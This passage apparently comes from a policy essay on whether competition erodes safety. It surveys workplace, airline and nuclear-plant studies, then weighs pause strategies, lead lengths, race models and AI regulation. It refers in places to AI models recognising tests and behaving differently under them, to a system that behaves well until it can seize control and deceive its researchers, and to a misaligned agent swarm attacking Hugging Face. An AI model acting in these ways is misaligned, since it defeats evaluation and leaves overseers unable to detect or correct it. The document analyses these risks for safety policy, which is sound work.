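Competition can reduce safety indirectly, by leaving firms less money to spend on it. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from American workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with the finances of the companies that owned them. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, its injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6 percent of the average rate.

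Bad management could cause both debt and injuries, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed some companies' cash flow but not others': a tax holiday in 2004, the financial crisis, and large swings in the price of oil. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by about 8 to 12 percent. None of these events was a true experiment, but a different hidden cause is unlikely to have produced the same result each time.

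Safety spending pays off slowly and its benefits are hard to measure, so a company short of money may cut it even when it would be profitable in the long run. Cohn and Wardlaw found that company value was 6.1 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in the injury rate. Injuries were therefore bad for owners too, but companies short of money still had more of them.

*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) supports this explanation. It found that safety got worse after companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors pressed them to cut costs. An earlier study found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations, but Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small and that a company can cut safety spending without breaking a rule.

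Strong demand can also erode safety. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that when world metal prices rose, American metal mines had substantially more injuries and broke more safety rules. Stopping work to take precautions costs more when the metal is worth more. Extra cash reduced injuries when it came without an increase in the value of production. Leading AI companies have recently had large cash reserves, which make precautions easier to afford, and rapidly growing demand, which makes delays more expensive.

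### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and asked whether lower profits led to more accidents the next year. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), her review of the research, reports that an increase of five percentage points in an airline's operating margin, say from 5 to 10 percent, went with about 5 percent fewer accidents and more than 15 percent fewer fatal ones.

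The relationship was strongest among small and mid-sized airlines and may not have existed at the largest. Rose suggests that large airlines could borrow more easily and that regulators may have watched them more closely. Among the largest airlines, higher profits went with more reported incidents (hazardous events short of an accident), but careful airlines may report more of them.

The main difficulty is that accidents are rare. The average airline in Rose's data had 1.3 accidents a year and one fatal accident about every six years, so a few crashes could change the estimate for fatal accidents a lot. A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found instead that airlines were safest when their profits were either far above or far below target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10 percent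 deviation from the target went with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. The riskiest airlines may therefore be those that are close to their target and might reach it by spending a little less.

### Two industries that did not get worse

Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board limited price competition among American airlines and made it hard for new ones to enter the market. Congress then removed most of these controls, and many people feared that price wars would lead airlines to skimp on maintenance. Rose reports that the accident rate was 54 percent lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. Accident rates had already been falling and kept falling at about the same pace.

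The rate of accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71 percent at the established airlines, when it should have risen if they had cut back on maintenance. A study of 42 jet engines found that airlines waited longer between repair shop visits, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. Lower fares probably also saved lives by leading some people to fly instead of driving, which is far more dangerous over most distances.

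From 1979 to 1986, passengers faced a higher risk of death on new jet airlines (1 in 870,000 flights) than on established ones (1 in 11.8 million). But only three of the 19 new airlines had a fatal accident, and each had just one, so the difference could easily have been much smaller by chance. The bigger weakness of the airline evidence is that all the airlines were deregulated at once, so nobody can say how safe flying would have become under the old rules. Accident rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the earlier trend.

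Congress had deregulated fares and routes, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still set safety standards. An airline that lost an aircraft could also expect higher insurance premiums and fewer passengers.

Nuclear power gives a cleaner comparison because American utilities sold only about half of the country's reactors to companies that charged market prices for electricity. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with those that regulated utilities kept, before and after the sales. She found that the reactors that were sold became safer and produced more electricity.

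The likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. A regulated utility can often pass the cost of an outage on to its customers, but a company selling at market prices bears the loss. Much of the maintenance that prevents outages also prevents accidents, so the owner had a commercial reason to do it. The study's main weakness is that Hausman could measure only fairly common events, and a plant could have fewer unplanned shutdowns but still be more likely to melt down.

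In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), Will Hunt looked for signs that competition was pushing aviation companies to rush AI into uses where a failure could cause a crash, and found little evidence of it. Companies were adopting AI slowly, partly because aviation's safety rules are strict. The finding is encouraging for aviation, but it is weaker evidence about AI companies, which developed without a regulator like the FAA.

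### What separates the cases

Four conditions help to explain the different results.

| Case | Does the buyer see the failure? | Does the firm bear the loss? | Is there an enforced minimum? | Are failures common enough to learn from? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests in New York | Yes, but the buyer wants it | Only if caught | Yes, but cheating is hard to detect | Yes | Worse with more rivals |
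| Protein structures | Yes, for experts who check the scores | Only partly | No regulator | Yes | Worse with more rivals |
| Workplaces | Workers see some hazards, customers few | Partly | Yes | Yes | Worse when money is short |
| Airlines | Passengers see crashes but not maintenance | Largely | Yes | Yes, for minor accidents | No worse after deregulation |
| Nuclear plants | No | Yes for outages, only partly for a meltdown | Yes | Yes for outages, no for meltdowns | Better after the sales |

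Competition's effect on safety depends only partly on whether buyers can see failures. Airline passengers can't inspect an engine, and Savage writes in a chapter on airline competition that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, yet flying became safer. In New York, customers saw the test results and contributed to the problem. Visibility can help when buyers want safety and can compare it. Habte cites a study in which public report cards gave hospitals a reason to improve care, especially where there was more competition.

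A legal minimum wasn't enough either. New York inspected each test facility at least once in 2010 and revoked or suspended 175 licenses, but a shop could still pass a car that polluted too much without much risk. The FAA had an easier task because an airline would struggle to hide a crash.

The two industries where safety did not get worse had a regulator, and their owners also lost money when equipment broke down. Five cases are too few to tell which of these mattered more, and safety got worse in workplaces even though they had some of both. The studies also measure different things. The workplace study is about shortage of money, which is only one possible effect of competition.

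### Where frontier AI fits

Customers notice many ordinary AI failures and have good reason to avoid them. But some customers are more like New York's drivers and would prefer a model with fewer safeguards, at least until someone else is harmed. Other failures stay hidden because they appear only when nobody is checking. An AI model may learn to recognize tests and behave differently in them without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen had to install a device to make its cars do this.

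The inspection studies suggest that if AI developers can choose their outside evaluators, an evaluator that fails too many models may lose work to a more lenient one. Sweden's experience suggests that banning evaluators from selling other services would not be enough to prevent this. Developers would have less influence over evaluators if someone else assigned and paid them.

AI companies bear some of the loss from unsafe systems. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it lost sales, as a reactor's owner does during an outage. But a broken reactor can't produce electricity, while a misaligned model can keep earning money until its developer chooses to withdraw it. Most of the harm from a large AI accident would fall on people outside the company, as it would in a meltdown.

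Regulation of frontier AI is much newer than regulation of aviation or nuclear power. Governments can draw on those industries' methods, and they can demand records and access that customers never get. But regulators also need to know what a safe system looks like. Aircraft inspectors know many of the ways an engine wears out, while specialists who tested Astra could not tell whether it was safe.

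AI developers have many small failures to learn from, because people use their models constantly and researchers can repeat a test thousands of times. But AI changes faster than aircraft do, so lessons from one model may not carry over to the next. On present evidence, frontier AI looks more like the airlines when a failure stops the product from working, and more like the emissions tests when customers don't notice or don't mind the failure.

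### Failures that nobody survives

Airlines became safer partly by investigating crashes, which nobody could do after a disaster that killed all of humanity. The safety records of these industries can't show whether competing firms would prevent such a disaster, because after every failure, people were still alive to study it and change the rules.

Researchers can use smaller failures as a proxy for larger ones if both have the same causes. Rose counts fatal and nonfatal accidents together on the grounds that the same process probably produces both. That is reasonable for aircraft, since a worn part that causes an emergency landing on one flight could cause a crash on another. The same assumption may not hold for AI, since a system that behaved well only until it could seize control might cause very few small failures first.

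A record without catastrophes would not settle the question either. Suppose developers build 30 generations of powerful AI, each with the same risk of catastrophe, p. The chance of getting through all 30 without one is (1 − p)^30, which is about 5 percent when p is 9.5 percent. By the usual statistical standard, a clean record would therefore rule out only risks above roughly 1 in 10 per generation. By comparison, Rose puts the risk of dying on an American domestic jet flight in the early 1980s at 1 in 7.4 million, a figure based on many millions of flights. The AI record would also be misleading if the catastrophe in question would kill everyone, because anyone alive to examine the record would find no catastrophes in it, however high the risk had been.

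## Can a leading developer pay for safety out of its lead?

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can delay for a while without falling behind. It could slow or stop its capability work when its systems become dangerous, spend the time on alignment, and release an aligned system before anyone else catches up. The alignment tax would be as large as before, but the developer could use its lead to absorb the delay. This plan requires no law or agreement with rivals.

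For the plan to work, the developer needs a lead long enough to be useful and has to know how long that lead is. It also has to keep others from stealing or copying its model, make real progress on alignment in the time it has, and stop before its own system is too dangerous to work on.

### How long the leads are

By Amodei's account, the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and they are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that first place on its index of AI capabilities changed hands about every seven weeks. Epoch also finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

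A developer's lead is the time it could pause development before its nearest rival caught up, which is not the same as the gap between them on an index. Epoch dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason. Between two American companies, the index gap could overstate or understate the lead, since the company that has just lost first place may have a better model in testing.

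An index also averages many skills, and Chinese developers seem to be closest in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software on its own. That skill matters a great deal in a race where AI does the research, so the relevant gap may be shorter than the average one.

On the other hand, followers move quickly partly because they have someone to follow. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Chinese companies train on the output of American models (distillation), buy training data months later at a much lower price, and hear which methods have worked. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That alone should put them about 13 months ahead, but distillation lets the Chinese developers make up about half of that gap. If the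 Americans stopped, their rivals could still learn from the models already on sale and might catch up fairly soon, but going further would be harder with nobody ahead of them. Mowshowitz similarly says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if the question is whether China would go on to push the frontier much further.

Some writers measure the lead in computing power. Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese labs are "not far behind" in model intelligence. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power, not a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the work, computing power increasingly replaces researchers, so a country with far more of it could slow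 down and still recover. But Parrack says this could fail if China pooled its computing power while American companies could not, or if export controls on chips broke down.

The Institute for Progress figures allow a rough estimate of how much lead time extra computing provides. Sixteen times as much computing is four doublings, so if those four doublings produce a 13-month lead, each adds a little over three months. American developers that gave up half their computing would then lose about a quarter of that lead.

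### What a lead can pay for

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader can sustain complete safety only if its lead is at least e times the cost of safety, where e is how much the runner-up minds losing. With e at 1, a three-month lead easily covers a six-week cost. For a two-year cost, the same rule gives these limits:

| Lead | Highest safety the leader can sustain, e = 1 | Highest safety the leader can sustain, e = 0.5 |
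|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12.5% | 25% |
| 7 months | 29% | 58% |
| 12 months | 50% | 100% |
| 24 months | 100% | 100% |

The model assumes that safety increases in proportion to the work done on it. If alignment depends on one long research project, a developer that finished half of it could gain almost no safety.

A developer can stretch its lead by slowing down instead of stopping. Suppose it is G months of progress ahead and continues at a fraction v of normal speed, while its rival moves at speed r:

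months until the rival catches up = G / (r − v)

A developer with a three-month lead over a rival working at normal speed stays ahead for three months if it stops, or six months if it works at half speed. But in those six months it makes three months' worth of progress, so slowing down helps only if its systems are not yet close to being dangerous.

The length of a delay can be a poor guide to how much of the lead it uses up. The AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining and found that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. In the same model, a 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid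 progress. The six weeks without pretraining therefore probably used up little of Anthropic's lead and gained little time for safety.

Holding back a finished model is different again, because competitors can't learn from it in the meantime. ChinaTalk supposes that learning from American models saves Chinese developers six months. If American companies kept each new model private for six months longer, Chinese companies would get new models to learn from about six months later, and the gap between the best models on each side might hardly change.

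### Where the plan can fail

A developer can't see its rivals' unreleased models, so it has to guess when they will catch up. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models in the newsletter Interconnects, goes further and argues that nobody can measure the frontier, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. Suppose a developer thinks its lead is somewhere between two and eight months, with every length equally likely. If it pauses for five months, the average, it has a 50 percent chance of losing first place. To keep that chance down to 10 percent, it can pause for only 2.6 months, almost 50 percent less than if it knew its lead was five months.

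The developer must also keep its model secure, because a thief who copied it would immediately erase the lead. Rivals can also pay to use a model and train their own on its outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defenses have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, and OpenAI says testers' success at recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. However, when a model writes code on a customer's own computer, rivals can still see its actions and train on them. ChinaTalk describes a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba that gathered 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. A developer could prevent this by keeping its best model private, but it would lose the sales that might have paid for the pause.

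People also disagree about whether the time would do much good. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone in a way worth studying. He calls current models a "gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. But by his own figures, no American company is a year ahead of the others, which is one reason he wants them to coordinate.

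*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that alignment research may be unable to flourish while capability research is on hold, because the two are almost inseparable. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, and they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and a few toy experiments. The objection is stronger against a pause in 2019 than against one now, since a developer that pauses today can still study its best model. But it can't study failures that appear only in the next model, so the argument still gives a developer some reason to delay pausing for as long as it safely can.

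A developer with a lead of only a few months would probably have to give much of the alignment research to AI. Mowshowitz, in *The Curve Bends You*, calls this hardly a plan. He considers alignment one of the hardest things for an AI to get right, even one that means well, and expects mistakes to grow as each system helps align the next. He says the companies are afraid they can't even align the AI they have today, which is the preliminary step.

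Finally, the developer has to choose when to stop. Stopping too early uses up its lead before systems become very dangerous, but if it waits too long, the system may already be able to deceive the people studying it. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. A developer with a three-month lead that stopped at the start of that six-month range would lose first place halfway through it.

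The developer would also face the strongest pressure to continue at that point, because it would have to hold back the most valuable model it had ever built.

### Pausing together

Careful developers can gain more time by stopping together. Suppose company A is one month ahead of B, two months ahead of C and six months ahead of D. If A stops alone, B catches up in a month. If A and B both stop, C catches up with A in two months. If C stops too, D needs six months to catch up with A. The group's lead is the gap between its most advanced member and the most advanced developer outside it, so an agreement that leaves out one close competitor gains very little time.

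Some members would give up more than others. D would pass C after four months, when A would still be ahead, so C might want a share of the profits or access to A's model in return for stopping. Each member would also need a way to check that the others had stopped. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would require government support.

If all the leading American companies joined, the relevant lead would be the one over China, which ChinaTalk estimates at perhaps seven to nine months. That is shorter than the year or two Amodei has in mind, and far shorter than the many years Lifland thinks necessary.

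### Plans for different amounts of time

In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt set out four plans that depend on how much time political and commercial conditions allow:

- Plan A relies on a strong international agreement that allows a slowdown of perhaps ten years.
- Plan B relies on the United States government, which makes extending the American lead a priority and so gives developers one to three years for safety.
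- In Plan C, the leading company has a lead of two to nine months over less careful rivals and is willing to spend much of it.
- In Plan D, the company won't spend much of its lead, and a few dozen concerned employees at most do what they can with modest resources.

Under Plan C, the time a company spends on safety comes entirely out of its own lead. The plan could cover a six-week delay but not a two-year one, which would need Plan A or a favorable version of Plan B.

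The AI Futures Project also uses the labels Plan A and Plan B, but with slightly different meanings. Its Plan A, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, centers on a joint system of AI regulation run by the United States and China. Under Plan B, the fallback, Lifland says the United States should first pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China is determined to race regardless, the United States should resume development as slowly as it can without losing, and try to slow China down.

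A leading developer can lengthen its lead by speeding up or by slowing a rival. Slowing a rival has the advantage of not bringing dangerous systems any closer, but it could make the rival less willing to negotiate.

### Alexander's fallback

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended a version of Plan C in his autumn 2026 essay *Against SURA*. SURA, his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is the position that companies worried about alignment should stop even if their rivals don't, that their employees should quit, and that countries should restrict AI on their own.

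Alexander's first choice is a pause that includes everyone, and his second is one among the companies that take alignment most seriously. He objects to demanding that those companies stop alone if both of these fail. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarizes the fallback that Alexander wants to preserve:

1. The companies that take alignment seriously race to widen their lead over the ones that don't.
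2. Just before AI becomes superintelligent in a really dangerous way, they agree to pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the other companies catch up.

If the careful companies had already stopped, they would have no lead to spend, and one of the careless companies would be in front.

Alexander thinks a really good version of this plan would have at least a 90 percent chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, replied that it was "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. As Mowshowitz quotes the exchange, Alexander then explained that he puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 25 percent and assumed the risk would be a little less than half as large if the plan went really well. The 90 percent therefore comes from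 his general view of the risk, not from an estimate of what researchers could finish in that time. Someone who thinks the work will take years gets no independent reason from it to expect success.

### The replies to Alexander

Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause may well not happen, and that many of the futures that turn out well could depend on the fallback. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that calls to stop would ruin the fallback, and expects reasonable ones to improve its chances. He also thinks the companies would probably fail to carry out the plan even if it could work in principle. He believes that even if alignment were solved, current ideas about what to do with the resulting AIs would still end in disaster.

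Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, a company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with other companies. Its researchers move to alignment or to improving products, so the company keeps its staff and can still earn money. If the pause does not lead others to do the same, the company resumes training.

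A temporary pause limits how much of its lead a company can lose. A company that is three months ahead could stop for six weeks and keep half its lead even if no rival paused too. But rivals who know the pause is temporary may wait for it to end rather than join it.

Alexander would instead ask each company to promise to stop if the others do. Irving argues that this is not necessarily easier to get than a pause. The company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and how they would respond, which companies tend not to do. Irving's own plan requires a similar judgment when the company decides whether to resume, but by then it has already stopped, so hesitation would prolong the pause rather than the race.

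Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to trying to widen the lead. Although the reasons are careful and well meant, he thinks Alexander's plan amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalist one. In both, powerful AI is dangerous and "we" are the good guys, so we should hurry to build it before the bad guys do. Buterin applies a standard he learned from Alexander's earlier essays, which is to act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. Racing fails this test because it works just as well for a careless developer as for a careful one. A developer's confidence that it is the responsible one doesn't help much either, since its rivals may just as sincerely believe the same of themselves.

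Alexander answered with analogies, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). He thinks war is evil, but he would not ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army. He would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons, but doesn't think any country should do so while its enemies keep theirs.

Pace suggests a different comparison, in which drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government and a group of citizens plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. He asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

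The two sets of analogies differ over what happens if the better side wins. A Ukrainian victory does not threaten to kill everyone, but a careful company that reaches superintelligence first could still cause a catastrophe if it had not solved alignment. Alexander's analogies fit if a few months would probably be enough to solve alignment. Otherwise, Pace's comparison is closer, because both developers would be building something they can't control.

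### Does building a lead speed up the race?

Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but says his strategy is to set an example, not to beat careless developers to powerful AI. Even so, Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to a group cited in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). The speedup doesn't prove Mowshowitz's claim that Anthropic's racing makes its rivals race too. The companies might all be speeding up because AI now does more of their research.

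How rivals respond largely determines whether building a lead makes sense. Suppose the leader is 24 months from a dangerous system at its present speed and its rivals are three months behind. The leader then speeds up by 20 percent and plans to stop as soon as it reaches the dangerous point:

| What happens | Leader reaches the danger point | Rivals reach it | Time the leader can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
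| Nobody speeds up | 24 months | 27 months | 3 months |
| Only the leader speeds up | 20 months | 27 months | 7 months |
| Rivals speed up by 10% | 20 months | 24.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Rivals also speed up by 20% | 20 months | 22.5 months | 2.5 months |

If the rivals don't respond, the leader gains four months to work on the most relevant system, and the date when a careless developer could build one doesn't change. If they match its speed, the leader has slightly less time to stop than before, and a careless developer could build the system four and a half months sooner.

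In the middle case, the leader gains six weeks at the end, when alignment research may be most useful, but everyone loses two and a half months overall. That would leave governments less time to negotiate an international agreement.

This can happen even if rivals don't decide to race. If they learn from the leader's products and published methods, the leader's progress speeds them up too. The case in which only the leader moves faster is therefore the least realistic, unless the leader can keep its advances secret.

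## Do mandatory minimum standards equalize the cost?

A developer that relies on its lead to make time for safety work has to stop that work when its rivals catch up. A law could remove that limit by requiring the rivals to do the same work. If every developer had to spend six weeks testing each new model, they would all release six weeks later and none would lose its place. The alignment tax would be as high as before, but skipping it would no longer bring an advantage.

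Voluntary promises are less reliable because each developer has to trust the others to keep theirs. In November 2026 Amodei argued that one company's retreat from its commitments is enough to endanger the public (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). He gave aviation and pharmaceuticals as examples (NTV, *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi*, 2026).

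### A legal minimum in the race model

Armstrong and colleagues' race model doesn't include laws, but it is easy to add one. In the original model, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can sustain a safety level of only 0.2 when e = 1, meaning that the runner-up considers losing as bad as a disaster. The added law could forbid any safety level below 0.5.

1. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must set its own safety below s − 0.2.
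2. It cannot legally go below 0.5, so it cannot overtake if s − 0.2 is 0.5 or less.
3. The leader can therefore sustain s = 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

If the runner-up's capability is 1 and the leader's is 1.2, the runner-up scores at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a leader with safety of 0.7 ties that score at 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. The leader can therefore win with safety just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls from 80 percent to about 30 percent.

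For other values of e, the highest safety the leader can sustain is:

s = min(1, max(lead/e, minimum + lead))

The term lead/e is the safety level the leader could sustain without the law. The law has an effect only if its minimum is higher than the level the runner-up would have chosen without it, which is (1 − e) × lead/e. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, that level is 0.2, so a minimum of 0.1 would change nothing, but a minimum of 0.5 would raise the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.7. In an even race, where safety is zero in the original model, a minimum of 0.5 produces safety of 0.5.

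So far the runner-up obeys the law. Suppose instead that it may cheat, and that inspectors catch a cheater with probability q, remove it from the race and fine it F, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. With e = 1 and the leader at 0.7, cheating is worth almost 0.5 to a runner-up that gets away with it, and obeying is worth nothing. Cheating doesn't pay if:

(1 − q) × 0.5 ≤ q × F

If inspectors catch half of all cheaters, the fine must be at least half the value of winning to deter cheating. If they catch only a fifth, the fine must be at least twice the value of winning. That could be more than the company owns, so very large fines are a poor substitute for good inspection.

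### Standards and subsidies in economics

Hayne Leland gave the standard economic argument for a legal minimum in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979). Buyers who can't judge quality pay a price that reflects the average, so sellers of better products leave the market because they can't recover their extra costs. Suppose a safe system is worth $100 to a buyer and an unsafe one $60, and half the systems on sale are safe. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay $80. If a safe system costs $90 to supply, its seller leaves, and the price drops to $60. A law that excludes the unsafe systems raises the price to $100 and brings the safe seller back.

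Leland found that a minimum standard is more likely to help when buyers care a lot about quality, place little value on the low-quality product and don't buy much less when prices rise. It is also more likely to help when quality is cheap to provide, so the case is strong for a safeguard that adds 1 percent to running costs and weaker for alignment work that delays a product by years. But Leland weighed only the interests of buyers and sellers. Harm to other people is a further reason for a minimum, and it could justify a very expensive one.

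In *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991), Uri Ronnen showed that a minimum standard can help even if buyers judge quality perfectly. The two sellers in his model offer different quality so that they don't have to compete as hard on price. A moderate minimum forces the seller of the worse product to improve it, and the other seller improves its own product to stay ahead. The products end up more alike, so the sellers compete harder on price and buyers get better quality for their money. The seller of the better product earns less. An AI company that attracts customers by being safer than its rivals could likewise lose some of that advantage if the law made its rivals safer.

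Governments could also pay part of the safety cost. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager studied this in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), using the model described earlier, in which developers divide their spending between safety and performance. Making computing cheaper for everyone doesn't necessarily improve safety, because developers may spend the savings on performance. When developers are alike, higher computing prices improve safety if performance grows faster with spending than safety does.

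Subsidizing one developer can work better than a minimum standard. In the model, a large enough subsidy reduces the risk of disaster to whatever level the government chooses. Helping a developer that is much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually reduces the total risk, but helping one that is only slightly more concerned often increases it. A government would therefore have to know how much developers differ in their concern for safety, and persuade the public to subsidize one rich company against another. A minimum standard doesn't require the government to choose a company, but the companies and their customers have to pay for it.

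### What the present laws require

The European Union, California and New York have laws that cover the most capable models. These laws differ most in how much the authorities can check.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based; the strictest duties generally start at 10^25 training operations | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft, report serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
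| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report critical incidents | Public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, action by the attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with thresholds close to California's | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator, action by the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

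Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, which Anthropic supported. Under this approach, developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents, and legislators later use this information to write more precise rules.

California's legal minimum is mostly disclosure. A developer must publish its own safety framework and follow it, but the state doesn't say how safe its models have to be. Disclosure could still support safety indirectly, since in Han and colleagues' model, cautious behavior spreads when others often catch and expose developers that cut corners. The EU's rules come closer to setting a minimum level of safety because they require providers to reduce systemic risks, although a provider and the AI Office may disagree about how much reduction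 is enough.

The American fines are tiny compared with the sums at stake. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine, based on a full year of Anthropic's revenue at that rate, would be about $2 billion. That is within the earlier estimate of $0.8 billion to $3.5 billion in sales lost to a six-week delay. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, which could cost a company more than the fine.

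The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026, has no legal penalty. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers of control:

- technical controls within the company, including monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment during training;
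- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and has problems fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

A company that did all of this well would probably be safer. But the accord doesn't create a common auditor or a single method of testing, so two companies could both comply and take very different precautions. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In the race model, such a promise restrains the runner-up only if it would lose more in reputation or customers by breaking the promise than it would gain by overtaking the leader.

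### What Amodei and OpenAI propose

In June 2026 Amodei called for binding federal rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Independent testers would examine every model above a computing threshold for four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block a model that failed, with protections against political favoritism. His November essay extended the idea to training and internal use, and listed five principles for a law:

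1. Risk assessment. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or organizations they license would carry out what Amodei calls "rigorous, mandatory testing", quoted in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.
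3. Embedded evaluators. Every company would have to admit evaluators of the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to accept, much as banks admit supervisors.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a new frontier model to make future models more capable.
5. Pacing the frontier. The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model whose capabilities had passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

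UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capability work, but prefers thresholds, which a regulator would set. The regulator could also make the waiting period much longer. Safety and alignment work would have narrow exemptions from the waiting period.

The wait would slow a developer most if it builds new models quickly. If a company finishes a frontier model every three months, a 90-day wait would end just as the next model is ready, so its capability research would always depend on the previous generation. If it finishes one model a year, it could use the newest for nine months. Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days, though the company may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The difference suggests that Amodei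 thinks developers can be much more cautious when the law binds their rivals too, though he also describes the 14 days as an experiment.

OpenAI has also moved toward common rules. On September 14, Altman called for a federal framework with consistent safety requirements and suggested independent auditors as one possibility, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Sam Altman Warns AI Could 'Lose Control' or Concentrate Power*. He said companies should not wait for the law before acting. OpenAI's November 30 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people and says developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. It argues that without shared standards, more careful developers would be at a disadvantage, citing as an example OpenAI's own pause in September, which came "at a real competitive cost".

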